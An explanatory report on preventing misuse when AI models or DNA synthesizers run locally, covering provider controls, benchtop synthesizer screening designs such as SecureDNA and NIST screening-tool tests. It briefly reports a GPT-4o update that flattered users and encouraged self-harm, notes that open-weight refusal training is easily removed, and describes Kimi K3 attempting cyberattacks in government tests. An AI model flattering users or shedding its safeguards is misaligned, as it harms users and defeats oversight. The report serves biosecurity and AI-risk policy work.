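# Preventing misuse when dangerous capability runs on local hardware

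## What does a provider control that a local machine does not?

Artificial intelligence models can help defend a computer network or attack one, and synthetic DNA helps researchers develop medicines but could also help someone build a pathogen. Efforts to prevent misuse of either have relied heavily on a provider in the loop, meaning a company that sees each user's request and decides whether to fill it.

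People can now download AI models that would have ranked among the best in the world a few months earlier, and laboratories can buy a benchtop machine that makes DNA. In both cases the user controls the hardware, so no outside company has to handle the request. How much protection is lost depends on what the company was doing to prevent misuse.

### Hosted models, open-weight models and mail-order DNA

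The AI models behind chatbots consist mostly of numbers, called parameters or weights, which the developer sets by training the model on large amounts of data. Anyone with the weights and enough computing hardware can run the model. A hosted model runs on its provider's servers, and people use it over the internet without having the weights. An open-weight model has weights that anyone can download, run and alter.

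The same model can be available both through a provider and for local use. The Chinese developer Moonshot AI offered K3.1 Pro through its apps immediately and promised in its *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* to publish the weights by November 4, 2026, which it did. Now that the weights are public, a provider's controls apply only to people who choose to use the model through a provider, and not to those who run it on their own servers.

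Mail-order DNA works much like a hosted model. A researcher sends a company a DNA sequence, written as a string of letters, and the company makes the molecule and ships it. Short pieces can arrive within 24 hours in many parts of the world and gene-length pieces in about a week, according to the Engineering Biology Research Consortium's *Strengthening a Safe and Secure Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening Ecosystem* (2025). Carter, in *Benchtop DNA Synthesis Devices*, found that nearly all synthetic DNA came from central providers that screened their customers and orders. A new generation of benchtop synthesizers, machines that make DNA or RNA to order in the user's own laboratory, was just entering the market at the time.

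### One DNA order and one chatbot request

A provider that processes each request can identify the user, refuse the request, keep a record, connect requests across time and accounts, suspend a user, update the safeguard, and report to the authorities.

Suppose a university biologist orders the gene for a fluorescent protein, a common laboratory marker, and gives a name, institution, address and contact details. The 2024 US framework for DNA synthesis expected providers to assess these details on every order, according to the Center for Health Security's compliance guide, *Providers* (2025). The company then does sequence screening, which compares the requested sequence with known sequences of concern. These are stretches of genetic code linked to a dangerous pathogen or toxin. In 2009 five large companies formed the International Gene Synthesis Consortium and agreed on a common screening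 protocol. Members check both the DNA and the proteins it could encode, according to ATUM's *World’s Top Gene Synthesis Companies Establish Tough Biosecurity Screening Protocol*. The fluorescent protein matches nothing of concern, so the company makes the gene and ships it.

A match would have led to fuller customer screening, to check who the buyer is and whether they have a legitimate use. Under the 2024 framework, the company had to vet both the individual and the institution. A checklist for providers from the Center for Health Security also includes asking whether the buyer will use the DNA or pass it to someone else. The trade outlet SynBioBeta reported that consortium members supply sequences from regulated pathogens and toxins only to verified laboratories doing legitimate research, and never to resellers. If the answers don't satisfy the company, it can refuse the order.

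A gene synthesis provider keeps records of its orders. ASPR, the preparedness arm of the US health department, advises providers to retain the customer's details, the sequence, the dates and the shipping address for at least three years, or longer if that isn't an undue burden. Consortium members committed to eight years. Staff can use these records to compare a new order with the same customer's earlier ones, or to notice that two accounts share an address. If the pattern looks wrong, the company can suspend the customer and notify the authorities, a right the consortium's members reserved in their protocol. When scientists identify a new sequence of concern, the company adds it to its database once, and every later order is checked against it.

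When a programmer asks a hosted model why some code keeps crashing, the provider knows which account sent the question, although an account may reveal less about a person than a laboratory's shipping address does. The text goes to the provider's servers, where a classifier, a program that sorts harmful text from harmless, may check it before it reaches the main model. The developer has also trained the model to refuse harmful requests, and another filter may check the answer on its way back. These checks have to be automatic because the exchange takes only seconds.

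Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, point out that hosting a model centrally lets a developer run customer checks, monitor for misuse and enforce its usage policy. Monitoring works best when the provider can see more than one request. A question about a crash is innocent by itself, but it might look different as the fortieth in a series about one hospital's login system. If the provider finds misuse, it can ban the account, and because it has both the account and the conversation, it can also inform the police.

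Casper and colleagues also cite OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o. Outside evaluators found that the updated model flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI restored the previous version. Because the model ran on OpenAI's servers, users had nothing to install and could not keep the faulty version.

### The same work done locally

If the programmer uses a downloaded model instead, the question stays on local hardware. The developer never learns that it was asked, so it has nothing to record, connect or report, and no account to suspend. Users can switch off any filters that came with the weights. Refusal training is part of the weights themselves, but *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes it as often easy to reverse for anyone who has them.

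A developer also cannot update the copies of a model that run on other people's machines. OpenAI had recalled GPT-4o, but it could not recall copies of its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, which had more than 3 million downloads a month when Casper and colleagues wrote. A developer can still halt further downloads, and AISI's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* says this can slow the spread. The developer also loses most of its evidence about how people use the model, which makes it harder to support a safety case, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe in a stated setting.

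Many users want a model outside the provider's control. According to AISI, the benefits of open weights include that no data goes back to the provider and that the provider cannot change or withdraw a model someone depends on. A company with confidential files has good reason to value that privacy. Unfortunately, the privacy and the loss of oversight both come from nobody else seeing the request, so it is hard to have one without the other.

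"Local" covers three different situations. In the mildest, the user owns a device that its maker can still reach, such as a benchtop synthesizer with a network connection. According to the Center for Health Security's *Manufacturers* (2024), the 2024 US framework required makers selling to federally funded customers to verify that buyers were legitimate and to keep records of orders. ASPR also recommends that makers of these machines identify sequences of concern before synthesis. A maker with a live connection could in principle perform all seven functions, but whether it does depends on the device's design and the law.

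A device kept offline has only the rules it had when it last connected. Its maker knows who bought it but does not learn what the owner makes with it, and cannot add a new sequence of concern to the device's list.

In the third situation, the capability is a file that can be copied without limit. A copy of a model's weights costs almost nothing to make, and an altered copy spreads as easily as the original. Even an offline synthesizer, by contrast, is a physical object that someone had to build and sell, and it needs a supply of chemicals.

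| Function | Device its maker can reach | Device kept offline | File copied without limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identify the user | At sale, and at each log-in | At sale only | At most the first downloader |
| Refuse a request | Yes, under current rules | Yes, under the rules of the last update | Only through training that users can undo |
| Keep a record | Yes, with the maker | Only on the device | Only if the user chooses to |
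| Connect requests | Across all the maker's machines | Within one machine at most | No |
| Suspend a user | Yes | No | No |
| Update the safeguard | Yes | Only if the owner reconnects it | New releases only; old copies remain |
| Report to the authorities | Yes | Only about the sale | No |

An owner can take a reachable device offline, so the first column holds reliably only for machines that stop working without a connection.

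### How far open-weight models trail hosted ones

Nobody can supervise a downloaded model, and how much that matters depends on what the model can do. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) reports when a publicly available proprietary model first reached each open-weight model's score on a common index. On December 3, 2026, the leading open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, with 337 points. Claude Fable 5.1, a hosted model from the US company Anthropic, had reached that level 93 days earlier, and the newest version, Fable 5.2, was at 368. The best American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind. The comparison excludes any stronger models that developers may be keeping private.

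Other estimates are mostly longer. The research group Epoch AI's tracker, *Open-weight models*, uses a different index and gives an average lag of four months between January and May 2026. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, another Chinese open-weight model, in April and placed it about eight months behind, as reported in Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*. Some of the spread comes from the choice of tests. Across 17 benchmarks, *How far behind are open models?* found a gap of 4 to 6 months on public ones and 8 to 10 months on those with private questions. Public tests probably understate the lag somewhat.

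For misuse, the gap between open-weight and closed models in dangerous skills matters more than the overall gap, and the best figures are for cyberattacks. In October 2026, Barry estimated that gap at 6 to 7 months for Epoch AI in *Open-weight models trail closed models in cyber capabilities by 6–7 months*. AISI's tests a few months earlier showed a gap of 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025.

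A lag in months gives little idea of how the models differ in practice. CAISI (2026) and AISI jointly tested Kimi K3, the predecessor of K3.1 Pro, against the strongest American hosted models, whose safeguards they had switched off to measure full ability. In one test, each model had to turn known software flaws into working attacks. The best hosted models achieved the most severe outcome, running code of the attacker's choice, in 20 of 41 cases on average, and Kimi K3 in none. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, Kimi K3 reached an average of step 17, and the best hosted models reached step 28.5. Yet Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts. The network had no active defenders, so the test was not equivalent to a real intrusion, but Kimi K3 could already occasionally take over a small, badly protected network.

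AISI treats the lag, somewhere between three and ten months on these estimates, as time for defenders to prepare. It is also roughly how long provider controls cover everyone who can use a given level of ability.

The hardware is a further obstacle, at least for the largest models. K3.1 Pro has 2.8 trillion parameters, of which about 104 billion are active at a time, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026). Moonshot built it by training Kimi K3 further, so the older model's needs are a fair guide. *Kimi K3*, a setup page for the model-running program vLLM, calls for at least eight of Nvidia's or AMD's top data-centre chips, and several machines for real traffic. Few people own such hardware, but they can rent it. Hyperstack, a cloud company, ran Kimi K3 in July 2026 on 32 older Nvidia chips at $64 an hour. A company that rents out chips knows who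 pays the bill, but it does not check each request as a chatbot company can. Other organisations can also host the model as a service (Krywko, 2026, *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race*). Their customers do go through a provider, but it is not the developer, and they can choose a lenient one.

Smaller models need far less hardware. In August 2025 Epoch AI found that a single gaming card costing under $2,500 could run models as good as the world's best from 6 to 12 months earlier. It added that the real lag may be longer, because developers are more likely to tune small models to particular tests. If the pattern has held, capabilities that take a rack of rented chips today will run on a desktop computer before long.

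### Hosted safeguards also fail

No provider's controls are perfect, so local controls should not have to be. Casper and colleagues note that both hosted and open-weight models can be vulnerable to jailbreaks, which are prompts that draw out behaviour the developer tried to prevent. Some providers block little to begin with. AISI and CAISI published their first findings on Kimi K3 on July 23, 2026, before Moonshot's planned release of the weights. In their tests, the model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting cyberattacks.

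DNA screening also has gaps. Companies had to demonstrate their screening ability to join the industry consortium but did not have to pass another test afterwards, according to EBRC's *Security Screening in Synthetic DNA Synthesis* (2022). The first US guidance, from ASPR, was voluntary. In June 2026, life scientists and former White House officials were still calling for mandatory screening and record-keeping, in a letter covered by GEN's *Open Letter* (2026). One company's careful screening does not help much if a buyer can go to a company that screens less carefully. Still, a provider that finds a gap in its screening can close it for all its customers at once, which the developer of a downloaded model cannot do.

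## Why are benchtop DNA synthesizers the main test case?

Mail-order DNA companies voluntarily screened orders for years before benchtop synthesizers, which let users make DNA themselves, began to threaten that safeguard. The machines are still few and limited, so makers and governments have time to decide how they should work. They are also easier to control than a downloaded AI model, so they are a good test of whether controls can still work without a provider handling each order.

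### How mail-order companies began to screen

In 2002, scientists at the State University of New York at Stony Brook reported that they had made poliovirus from synthetic genetic material, without a natural sample. One of them said the work was meant to warn about terrorism. At least one company was already looking for a safeguard. After the anthrax letters of 2001, the gene synthesis company Blue Heron Biotech agreed to try software that compared orders with the genomes of regulated pathogens, according to *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026).

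In June 2006, a reporter for the British newspaper The Guardian ordered a fragment of smallpox DNA under an invented company name and had it sent to a house in London. The fragment was 78 bases (letters of the genetic code) long, out of about 185,000 in the whole virus, and scientists had advised the reporter on how to keep it harmless. The supplier had not screened the order and did not know what it was selling (Morton, 2006, *Newspaper investigation highlights bioterror fears*).

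That summer Blue Heron and six other companies formed a consortium and worked with the FBI on a way to report suspicious orders. The companies also wanted to prevent badly drafted laws. In 2004 Congress had made it a crime to synthesize anything too similar to smallpox, and companies feared that an ordinary order could implicate them in a serious felony. The consortium relied on volunteers and eventually became inactive.

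By 2009 the companies disagreed about how much checking to pay for. Two of the largest, GeneArt and DNA2.0, proposed an automatic comparison with a chosen list of sequences, which was faster and cheaper than having experts examine the matches. Critics said it was less effective, and the two companies had withdrawn the plan by September. In November both helped found the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, whose protocol required an expert to review worrying matches. The US health department published draft guidance eight days later and a final version in October 2010.

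The guidance was voluntary even for researchers with federal grants, but a 2015 report from the J. Craig Venter Institute, a genomics research centre, found that companies widely followed it. In 2017 the consortium estimated that its members had about 80% of the world's commercial gene synthesis capacity, according to the Arms Control Association's *Regulatory Gaps in Benchtop Nucleic Acid Synthesis Create Biosecurity Vulnerabilities*.

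*How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain* (2026), from the Institute for Progress (IFP), a US think tank, cites several tests in which the industry's screening checks proved inadequate against a determined buyer. It attributes this to incentives, because companies pay for screening that benefits everyone. Companies also see little risk, since nobody is known to have built a biological weapon from synthetic DNA.

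### Why a machine in the laboratory undoes the arrangement

Voluntary screening could cover so much of the DNA synthesis trade because relatively few companies took part in it. IFP counts roughly 200 suppliers of gene-length DNA worldwide, about 70% of them in the United States, China and the European Union. Making long DNA accurately takes specialised methods and quality control, so customers cannot easily make their own.

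An order for DNA also reveals an unusual amount about the buyer's purpose. IFP and its research partners assessed more than 200 points where someone might interrupt the making of a biological weapon, from pipettes to safety cabinets, and found none as promising as synthetic DNA. Almost any biology laboratory might buy a pipette, so that purchase reveals very little, but a DNA sequence can show whether a customer wants part of the smallpox genome or the gene for a fluorescent protein.

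A laboratory with a benchtop synthesizer places no such order, so unless the maker has built in a check, nobody outside gets that information.

As early as 2004, the Harvard geneticist George Church proposed licensing synthesis instruments and their chemical supplies as well as screening DNA orders. A 2007 report on governing synthetic genomics listed owners of benchtop machines among the groups that rules might cover. The 2010 guidance, however, was written for companies that sold DNA. In an interview carried by KPBS (2019), James Diggans, a biosecurity expert at a DNA supplier, said the machines should do their own screening and compared this to the controls in photocopiers.

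Buyers have good reasons to want the machines. A team that designs a piece of DNA, tests it and then revises the design may spend much of its time waiting for deliveries. Some drug companies also want to keep new sequences secret, which they can do with a machine on an internal network. DNA Script, a French manufacturer, made a broader case in an interview with AIChE, the American chemical engineers' society: "Scientists shouldn't have to let third parties control their access to DNA." Customer and sequence screening are forms of third-party control, so the makers' sales pitch conflicts with biosecurity policy.

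### What the Nuclear Threat Initiative recommended

The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a nonprofit security organisation, published the fullest public study of the problem in May 2023. The study drew on more than 30 interviews with people from synthesizer companies, the wider biotechnology industry, research and biosecurity. It did not seek consensus among them, and they disagreed on several important points.

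Most thought that widespread use of the machines would make it meaningfully easier to misuse synthetic DNA. A few said it would change little, because anyone with the skills to do harm could already get DNA in other ways. Carter answered that the new machines would reduce the skill needed for everyone.

The interviewees also disagreed about privacy. Makers of the older type of machine, which has been sold for decades, cannot see what their customers synthesize, and many of those customers insist on this privacy. Some newer machines send each sequence to the manufacturer, which needs it to make the product accurately and could screen it at the same time. A few interviewees therefore considered the newer machines more secure. Others expected customers to demand more confidentiality than the manufacturers planned to offer, which would eliminate the security advantage if the manufacturers agreed.

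Carter recommended that manufacturers check customers before selling a machine and keep verifying who uses it afterwards. Carter also recommended that they screen every piece of DNA to at least the minimum standard of mail-order companies, preferably by having the machine send the sequence to the manufacturer before making the DNA. The next section covers whether such designs work. Research funders could require their grantees to buy only from manufacturers that screen, and journals could ask the same of their authors.

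Governments were to issue voluntary guidance first and plan for binding rules within two years, covering machines that can automatically make accurate double-stranded DNA of 200 base pairs or more. The target date was May 2025. The US policy came in November 2026 and covers only federally funded science. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* urges Congress to close that gap.

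In June 2026, IFP counted fewer than 50 people worldwide working full-time on DNA synthesis security, and none working full-time on the security of benchtop machines. *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026), an update from the biosecurity funder Sentinel Bio, described the same situation in November.

### What the machines can do

In 2023 Carter listed six companies that sold or were developing benchtop machines, two of them with older designs. By December 2024 only one synthesizer using the newer, enzyme-based chemistry was on sale, according to IFP's *Securing Benchtop DNA Synthesizers* (2024). It cost $292,000 and made strands of up to 120 bases. Strands that long are useful for everyday work such as diagnostic tests, but a typical gene-length order is 500 to 5,000 bases.

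Carter thought it very likely that benchtop machines would be able to make DNA 5,000 to 7,000 bases long by some point between 2025 and 2028. One company expected to sell a machine that automated the whole process before the end of 2023, but a year after that deadline IFP still listed full automation as planned.

IFP also worked with Metaculus, a forecasting platform, to get estimates from professional forecasters, who expected slower progress than Carter did and very few sales.

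| Forecast made in December 2024 | Central estimate | 25th to 75th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| First benchtop machine to make 5,000 bases | September 2028 | August 2027 to May 2030 |
| First benchtop machine to make 10,000 bases | July 2030 | July 2028 to January 2033 |
| Cheapest 5,000-base machine in 2030 | $190,000 | $112,000 to $298,000 |
| Machines sold worldwide that can make 1,000 bases | 92 | 17 to 297 |
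| Machines sold worldwide that can make 5,000 bases | 54 | 11 to 172 |

It is too early to judge these forecasts, but recent news fits the slower timetable. DNA Script was offering its machine for single-stranded DNA when it took on an Indian distributor in July 2026, according to SelectScience's *DNA Script expands on-demand DNA synthesis in India*. In November, Monrad and colleagues were still writing about the need to secure machines that make short strands.

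They also wrote that, because of recent technical advances, screening gene-length DNA is no longer a sufficient safeguard by itself. This is a reason not to treat 5,000 bases as the point where the risk begins. If they are right, the machines already on sale need attention too, and policymakers have less time than the forecasts suggest.

### Reasons to doubt the threat

Benchtop machines may never take much business from the central suppliers. IFP notes that some suppliers sell DNA close to or below cost. Suppliers can adopt the same new chemistry and automation as the machine makers, and their customers don't have to spend hundreds of thousands of dollars up front. They also sell far longer DNA. The University of Iowa Research Park (2026) announced that one large supplier, Integrated DNA Technologies, had arranged in January 2026 to offer pieces of up to 50,000 bases, more than 400 times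 the length that DNA Script's machine could make.

Some of Carter's interviewees expected benchtop machines to remain a small niche. Others thought they could spread widely if they became cheaper and more reliable, although most agreed that well-funded laboratories would be the main users for the foreseeable future. In these laboratories, many people often share an expensive machine, which makes it harder to misuse.

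The argument about cost is persuasive for ordinary customers but weaker for someone with bad intentions, who might pay a great deal to avoid screening. Low sales would still help, because a manufacturer can track 54 machines much more easily than 54,000.

Another objection is that DNA is only one of many things a person would need to make a biological weapon. The Arms Control Association, which wants stricter rules, accepts that the process is still complex and requires extensive expertise. Carter's study concluded that near-future machines would make DNA easier to get but were unlikely to help much with turning it into a working pathogen or designing a more dangerous one. When the first US guidance came out, some critics argued that a person would also need tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people gain by working in a laboratory and cannot easily get from written instructions.

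This objection is probably weaker now than it was in 2010. In *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, Mehta and Hopkins (2026) argue that advances in AI now affect nearly every step of developing a biological weapon. They regard synthesis, which turns a digital sequence into physical material, as the main remaining point for intervention. If AI does make the other steps easier, access to DNA will matter more. Monrad and colleagues at Sentinel Bio are less sure that synthesis will keep this role. They write that screening could become less robust than they had hoped, and that they would then give it lower priority.

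### How far the comparison with AI models goes

A drug company with a secret sequence wants an offline synthesizer for much the same reason that a company with confidential files wants a downloaded model. The local version also lags behind the central one in both fields, but the gap is a few months for AI models and very wide for DNA synthesis.

A synthesizer receives only DNA sequences, which software can compare with a list of known dangerous sequences. The comparison is imperfect, but the task is well defined. A language model, by contrast, can be asked about anything, and the same question may be harmless from one person and dangerous from another.

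The larger difference from a downloaded model is that a synthesizer is a physical object, so its manufacturer can ask who each buyer is. Several of Carter's interviewees said the newer machines may also need patented cartridges, which would keep customers in contact with the manufacturer for as long as they use the machine. Running a downloaded model takes only a computer and electricity, which the developer usually doesn't sell.

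Old synthesizers share a problem with released models because they remain in use after the rules change. 王 (2026) reported in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* that Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University criticized the new US policy on these grounds, since it covers only new machines. But a manufacturer can at least offer to buy back an old machine, which the policy encourages but does not require. Buying back a model would achieve nothing because the seller could keep a copy.

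Tampering with a synthesizer also has more limited consequences, because disabling its checks affects only one machine, whereas an altered model can spread to anyone who downloads it.

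## Can a synthesizer in the user's own lab refuse dangerous sequences?

A benchtop synthesizer can refuse dangerous sequences. Its computer receives the whole sequence before the machine mixes any chemicals, so the software can check it first, as a mail-order company can. It is harder to keep the check up to date and to have somebody respond when it flags a sequence.

The published designs differ mainly in where the check takes place. The machine can compare each sequence with a list stored on the device, send the request to a remote server, or stay offline and make the sequence only after someone brings permission from outside.

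### Screening on the machine itself

IFP describes a typical machine as a computer that runs the screening software, connected to a liquid handler that builds the DNA. A researcher loads a sequence, perhaps from a USB stick, and the computer compares it with a stored list of sequences of concern. If nothing matches, the computer sends instructions to the liquid handler; otherwise, the machine makes nothing. No information leaves the laboratory in either case.

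Storing the list of dangerous sequences on the synthesizer creates its own problem, because every owner would have a copy. Most known dangerous sequences are public, but a good list would also include newly discovered threats that governments might not want to publicize. Under ASPR's 2023 guidance, makers should not store the list in an unencrypted or extractable form. IFP advises them not to store it on the device at all, which would rule out on-device screening as usually understood.

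IFP's main objection is that a fully offline machine can do no more than refuse a sequence. Nobody outside the lab learns of the refusal, so nobody follows it up as a mail-order company's staff would. The user can try again the next day, and at worst, repeated attempts make the machine stop working.

The list also goes out of date, although ASPR asks for regular updates. A manufacturer could program the machine to stop when its list is too old, but the machine would still miss anything new between updates. And if no machine shares information about its requests, no one can notice a worrying pattern across several of them.

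These are good arguments against relying on an offline machine's refusals, but refusals are still worth having because a careless or unskilled person may give up after one. IFP itself doubts that the first safeguards of any kind will stop an attacker with advanced skills and permanent access to a machine, and Carter suggests thinking of all such measures as "speed bumps".

### Screening by a remote server

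In the second design, the machine sends each request over the internet to a screening service, which keeps the list of sequences of concern, and starts work only if the service approves. This involves a provider again, and it can still perform all seven of its functions, although it may be able to identify only the machine that sent a request unless each user has to log in.

In the simplest version, the server reads every sequence, and a drug company's sequence may be its product. IFP notes that a successful vaccine candidate can be worth billions of dollars, and it lists theft of customers' sequences among the attacks makers should prepare for. A server holding many companies' unpublished designs would be an obvious target.

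SecureDNA, a free screening system run by a Swiss foundation, lets a synthesizer check a sequence without revealing it. As Baum, Berlips and colleagues (2024) describe in *A system capable of verifiably and privately screening global DNA synthesis*, the synthesizer's software first cuts the sequence into short overlapping pieces. It must then check whether any of them also occur in a dangerous sequence, without showing the pieces to anyone.

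One approach is to scramble the pieces with a hash, a function that nobody can run backwards. The same piece always gives the same result, so a server can still look for matches among scrambled pieces. But the pieces are so short that someone could scramble every possible one and use the results as a dictionary to decode an order. Adding a secret key to the function would prevent this, but the laboratory and the database would both need the key, and each could then decode the other's data.

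SecureDNA therefore gives the key to neither of them and keeps it on separate computers called keyservers. The machine turns each piece into a number and disguises it before sending it to the keyservers. In the standard version of this technique, the machine raises the number to a random power, the keyserver raises the result to the power of the secret key, and the machine then undoes the random power. This leaves the machine with the piece scrambled by the secret key, though it never had the key, and the keyserver's operator cannot tell what the piece was.

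The machine sends the scrambled pieces to the database, which contains dangerous sequences scrambled with the same key. The database returns a decision, which is advisory for a mail-order company but final for a benchtop machine. If no piece matches, the database's operator learns only the length of the order and possibly whether it shares pieces with other orders. If a piece matches, the operator learns which entry it matched.

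The list gets the same protection. The operator holds only scrambled entries, so scientists can add a newly discovered threat without publishing it.

Anyone who obtained the whole key could decode both the orders and the list, so SecureDNA splits the key into shares held by several keyservers. In one example, any three of five keyservers can process a request together. Work can continue if two fail, and an intruder would have to break into three before the shares next change, which might be every two weeks. The keyservers also limit how many requests they answer, so that nobody can use them to test every possible piece.

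Privacy reduces the service's oversight. Every machine has a certificate, a kind of digital identity card, and SecureDNA counts the matches under each one, so its staff can spot unusual behaviour without reading any sequences. Unlike a mail-order company, however, they cannot reread old orders when scientists discover a new threat. Baum and colleagues suggest storing the scrambled pieces and giving the old keys to trusted parties, who would release them only after a catastrophe.

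The system also gives the machine's owner a signed, dated statement of which version of the list it used. If someone later misused the DNA, a laboratory could use the statement to show that it had screened the order.

Speed and cost are not serious obstacles. In tests, a $50 computer screened more than 100 bases a second on each processor core. At that speed, screening a full run of 96 strands of 120 bases, the most DNA Script's machine makes at once, would take less than two minutes on a single core.

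*Analysis of the Security Design, Engineering, and Implementation of the SecureDNA System* (Sherman, Romanik Romano and colleagues, 2026) found a weakness in how parts of the system confirmed each other's identity, but did not break the cryptography. A software update has since fixed the weakness.

Baum and colleagues accept that no software can enforce screening if the synthesizer's hardware works without it, and better cryptography does not change this. The maker has to build a machine that will not run until it receives approval.

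### Carrying permission to an offline machine

A machine built that way needs an outside screener's approval for each sequence, but the approval does not have to arrive over a network. IFP describes a form of remote authorisation for air-gapped laboratories, which have no connection to outside networks. It uses a hardware token, a small device that carries digital credentials.

Suppose a vaccine laboratory keeps its synthesizer in an air-gapped building. A researcher submits a DNA order from a connected computer elsewhere, and a server screens it. If the server approves the order, it issues a digital certificate that covers only that sequence and is tied to a physical token. Someone carries the token into the building and presents it to the synthesizer, which can then make the approved sequence. According to IFP, SecureDNA has already put this design into benchtop machines.

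An offline synthesizer that does its own screening makes anything its list does not forbid. Requiring a token limits it to sequences a screener has approved, so it does not need a current list.

| Function | On-device screening, offline | Remote server | Hardware token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identify the user | By local log-in only | The machine always; the user if log-ins go with requests | When someone requests approval |
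| Refuse a request | Yes, using the stored list | Yes | Yes |
| Keep a record | Only on the machine | Yes, with the screener | Requests with the screener; actual use only on the machine |
| Connect requests | Within one machine | Across machines | Across machines |
| Suspend a user | No | Yes | Yes, by refusing further approvals |
| Update the safeguard | Only when someone installs an update | Yes, on the server | Yes, on the server |
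| Report to the authorities | No | Yes | Yes |

The token design keeps nearly everything a live connection offers. The screener knows what the laboratory asked for, but not what the machine did afterwards unless someone brings back its log. Tokens are also less convenient, which will bother a team that bought a synthesizer to avoid waiting for deliveries. Someone has to carry a token across the site for every new sequence, although one trip could presumably cover a whole batch.

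### Users who need privacy or isolation

Some users would still prefer on-device screening. According to IFP, they argue that a connected machine gives hackers a way in, that sequences may leak, and that some facilities have no internet connection. If the rules required a connection, these facilities could not use the machines, and the industry would lose a significant part of its market.

SecureDNA addresses the worry about leaks fairly well, and the token addresses isolated networks, but laboratories still depend on an outside organisation. If the screening service shuts down or stops serving a particular country, affected laboratories can no longer make DNA on machines that require its approval. Splitting the key protects against the failure of a few keyservers but not against the end of the service.

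Encryption also does not resolve DNA Script's complaint about third parties controlling access to DNA, because a screener that cannot read a sequence can still block it. But a maker that installs a list of forbidden sequences on the machine also controls access. No design will satisfy people who object to any outside control, because they object to screening itself.

The hardest case is a facility that will not let even a scrambled order out or an outside token in. On-device screening may be the only kind it can use, and that would require more supervision from people on site. Some of Carter's interviewees thought an institution's own biosafety committee could oversee users better than a distant manufacturer, because it knows them. Offline use makes more sense as an exception than as the default, and the US policy of November 2026 takes this approach. It requires machines to refuse jobs that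 a verified screener has not authorised but, as NTI explains, allows limited offline use under verified conditions.

### How well screening tools recognise dangerous sequences

Every design depends on software to tell dangerous sequences from harmless ones. Besides SecureDNA, one of the main free tools is the Common Mechanism, which Wheeler, Carter and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Developing a Common Global Baseline for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*. It looks for known sequences of concern, checks whether the closest match is a regulated pathogen, and identifies harmless genes that it can clear. They built it to make screening easier to adopt, and listed the difficulty of adapting screening to benchtop machines among the barriers to adoption.

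The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) compared six tools, including these two, on the same sequences (Laird, Flyangolts and colleagues, 2025, *Inter-tool analysis of a NIST dataset*). NIST took 499 fragments from the genes of regulated bacteria and viruses and 500 from organisms not known to cause human disease. Nearly all were 200 bases long. NIST removed the labels and shuffled the fragments. Four developers ran their own tools and returned the results, and NIST ran the other two.

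The six tools caught between 95.2% and 99.8% of the dangerous fragments and wrongly flagged between 0% and 3.3% of the harmless ones. Each tool labelled between 97.3% and 99.8% of all fragments correctly. All six matched NIST's labels on 923 of the 999 fragments, and a majority vote among them would have labelled all 999 correctly.

Many of the disagreements were about definitions. Just over half of the harmless fragments that at least one tool flagged came from a common laboratory strain of *E. coli*, which has dangerous relatives. Some developers disagreed with NIST about whether a gene that helps a bacterium survive should count as dangerous if harmless bacteria have it too. Several of the tools' developers helped write the study, but they did not have the labels during the test. The scores are therefore probably a fair measure of performance on clear, natural sequences.

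Since August 2025, NIST has also offered a monthly test for companies that make DNA. Each set has 1,000 sequences, of which 200 dangerous and 200 harmless ones count towards the score. By July 2026, the median company had a sensitivity of 96.75% and an accuracy of 97.88%, according to NIST's *Biosecurity for Synthetic Nucleic Acid Sequences*. At that sensitivity, a company misses six or seven of the 200 dangerous sequences. The results depend on both the screening tool and how the company sets it up.

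To pass, a company needs a sensitivity above 95% but an accuracy of only 75%, so a company that caught every dangerous sequence could flag nearly half of the harmless ones and still pass. This standard is reasonable for a supplier, because its staff can review each flagged order and missing a dangerous one is far worse than flagging a harmless one. It would be useless for an offline machine, where every flag stops someone's work.

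The test also does not fit the machines now on sale. Its fragments are 200 bases long, but DNA Script's machine makes strands of at most 120. NIST is preparing a new set with fragments as short as 50 bases. All six tools could already screen 50-base sequences when Laird and colleagues compared them, but good scores at 200 bases do not show how well the tools screen shorter sequences.

Some screening tools missed AI-designed variants of dangerous sequences until developers fixed the tools, so a synthesizer that rarely gets updates could keep such a weakness long after connected machines have been fixed. Monrad and colleagues warn that many current screening methods may need further fixes. A variant that passes screening may still be harmless. In experiments with harmless proteins, NIST and its partners found that AI-designed variants with a predicted structure similar to the original's did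 not necessarily still work.

### Ten halts a week

Even a very accurate screening tool will flag some harmless sequences if it checks enough of them. Suppose a shared laboratory makes 2,000 harmless sequences a week, or about 21 full runs on a machine that makes 96 strands at a time. If the tool has a false-alarm rate of 0.5%, the machine would halt about 10 of them every week.

The same calculation for the six tools in the NIST comparison gives very different results. Laird and colleagues did not reveal which tool was which.

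| Tool | Dangerous fragments missed | Harmless fragments flagged | Halts per 2,000 harmless sequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2% | 0.4% | 8 |
| B | 3.4% | 0% | 0 |
| C | 0.4% | 2.2% | 44 |
| D | 0.2% | 3.3% | 66 |
| E | 4.8% | 0.6% | 12 |
| F | 0.2% | 0.2% | 4 |

These rates are rough, since each comes from only 500 harmless fragments and tool F's is based on a single mistake. A laboratory's own work could also produce more or fewer alarms than the test did.

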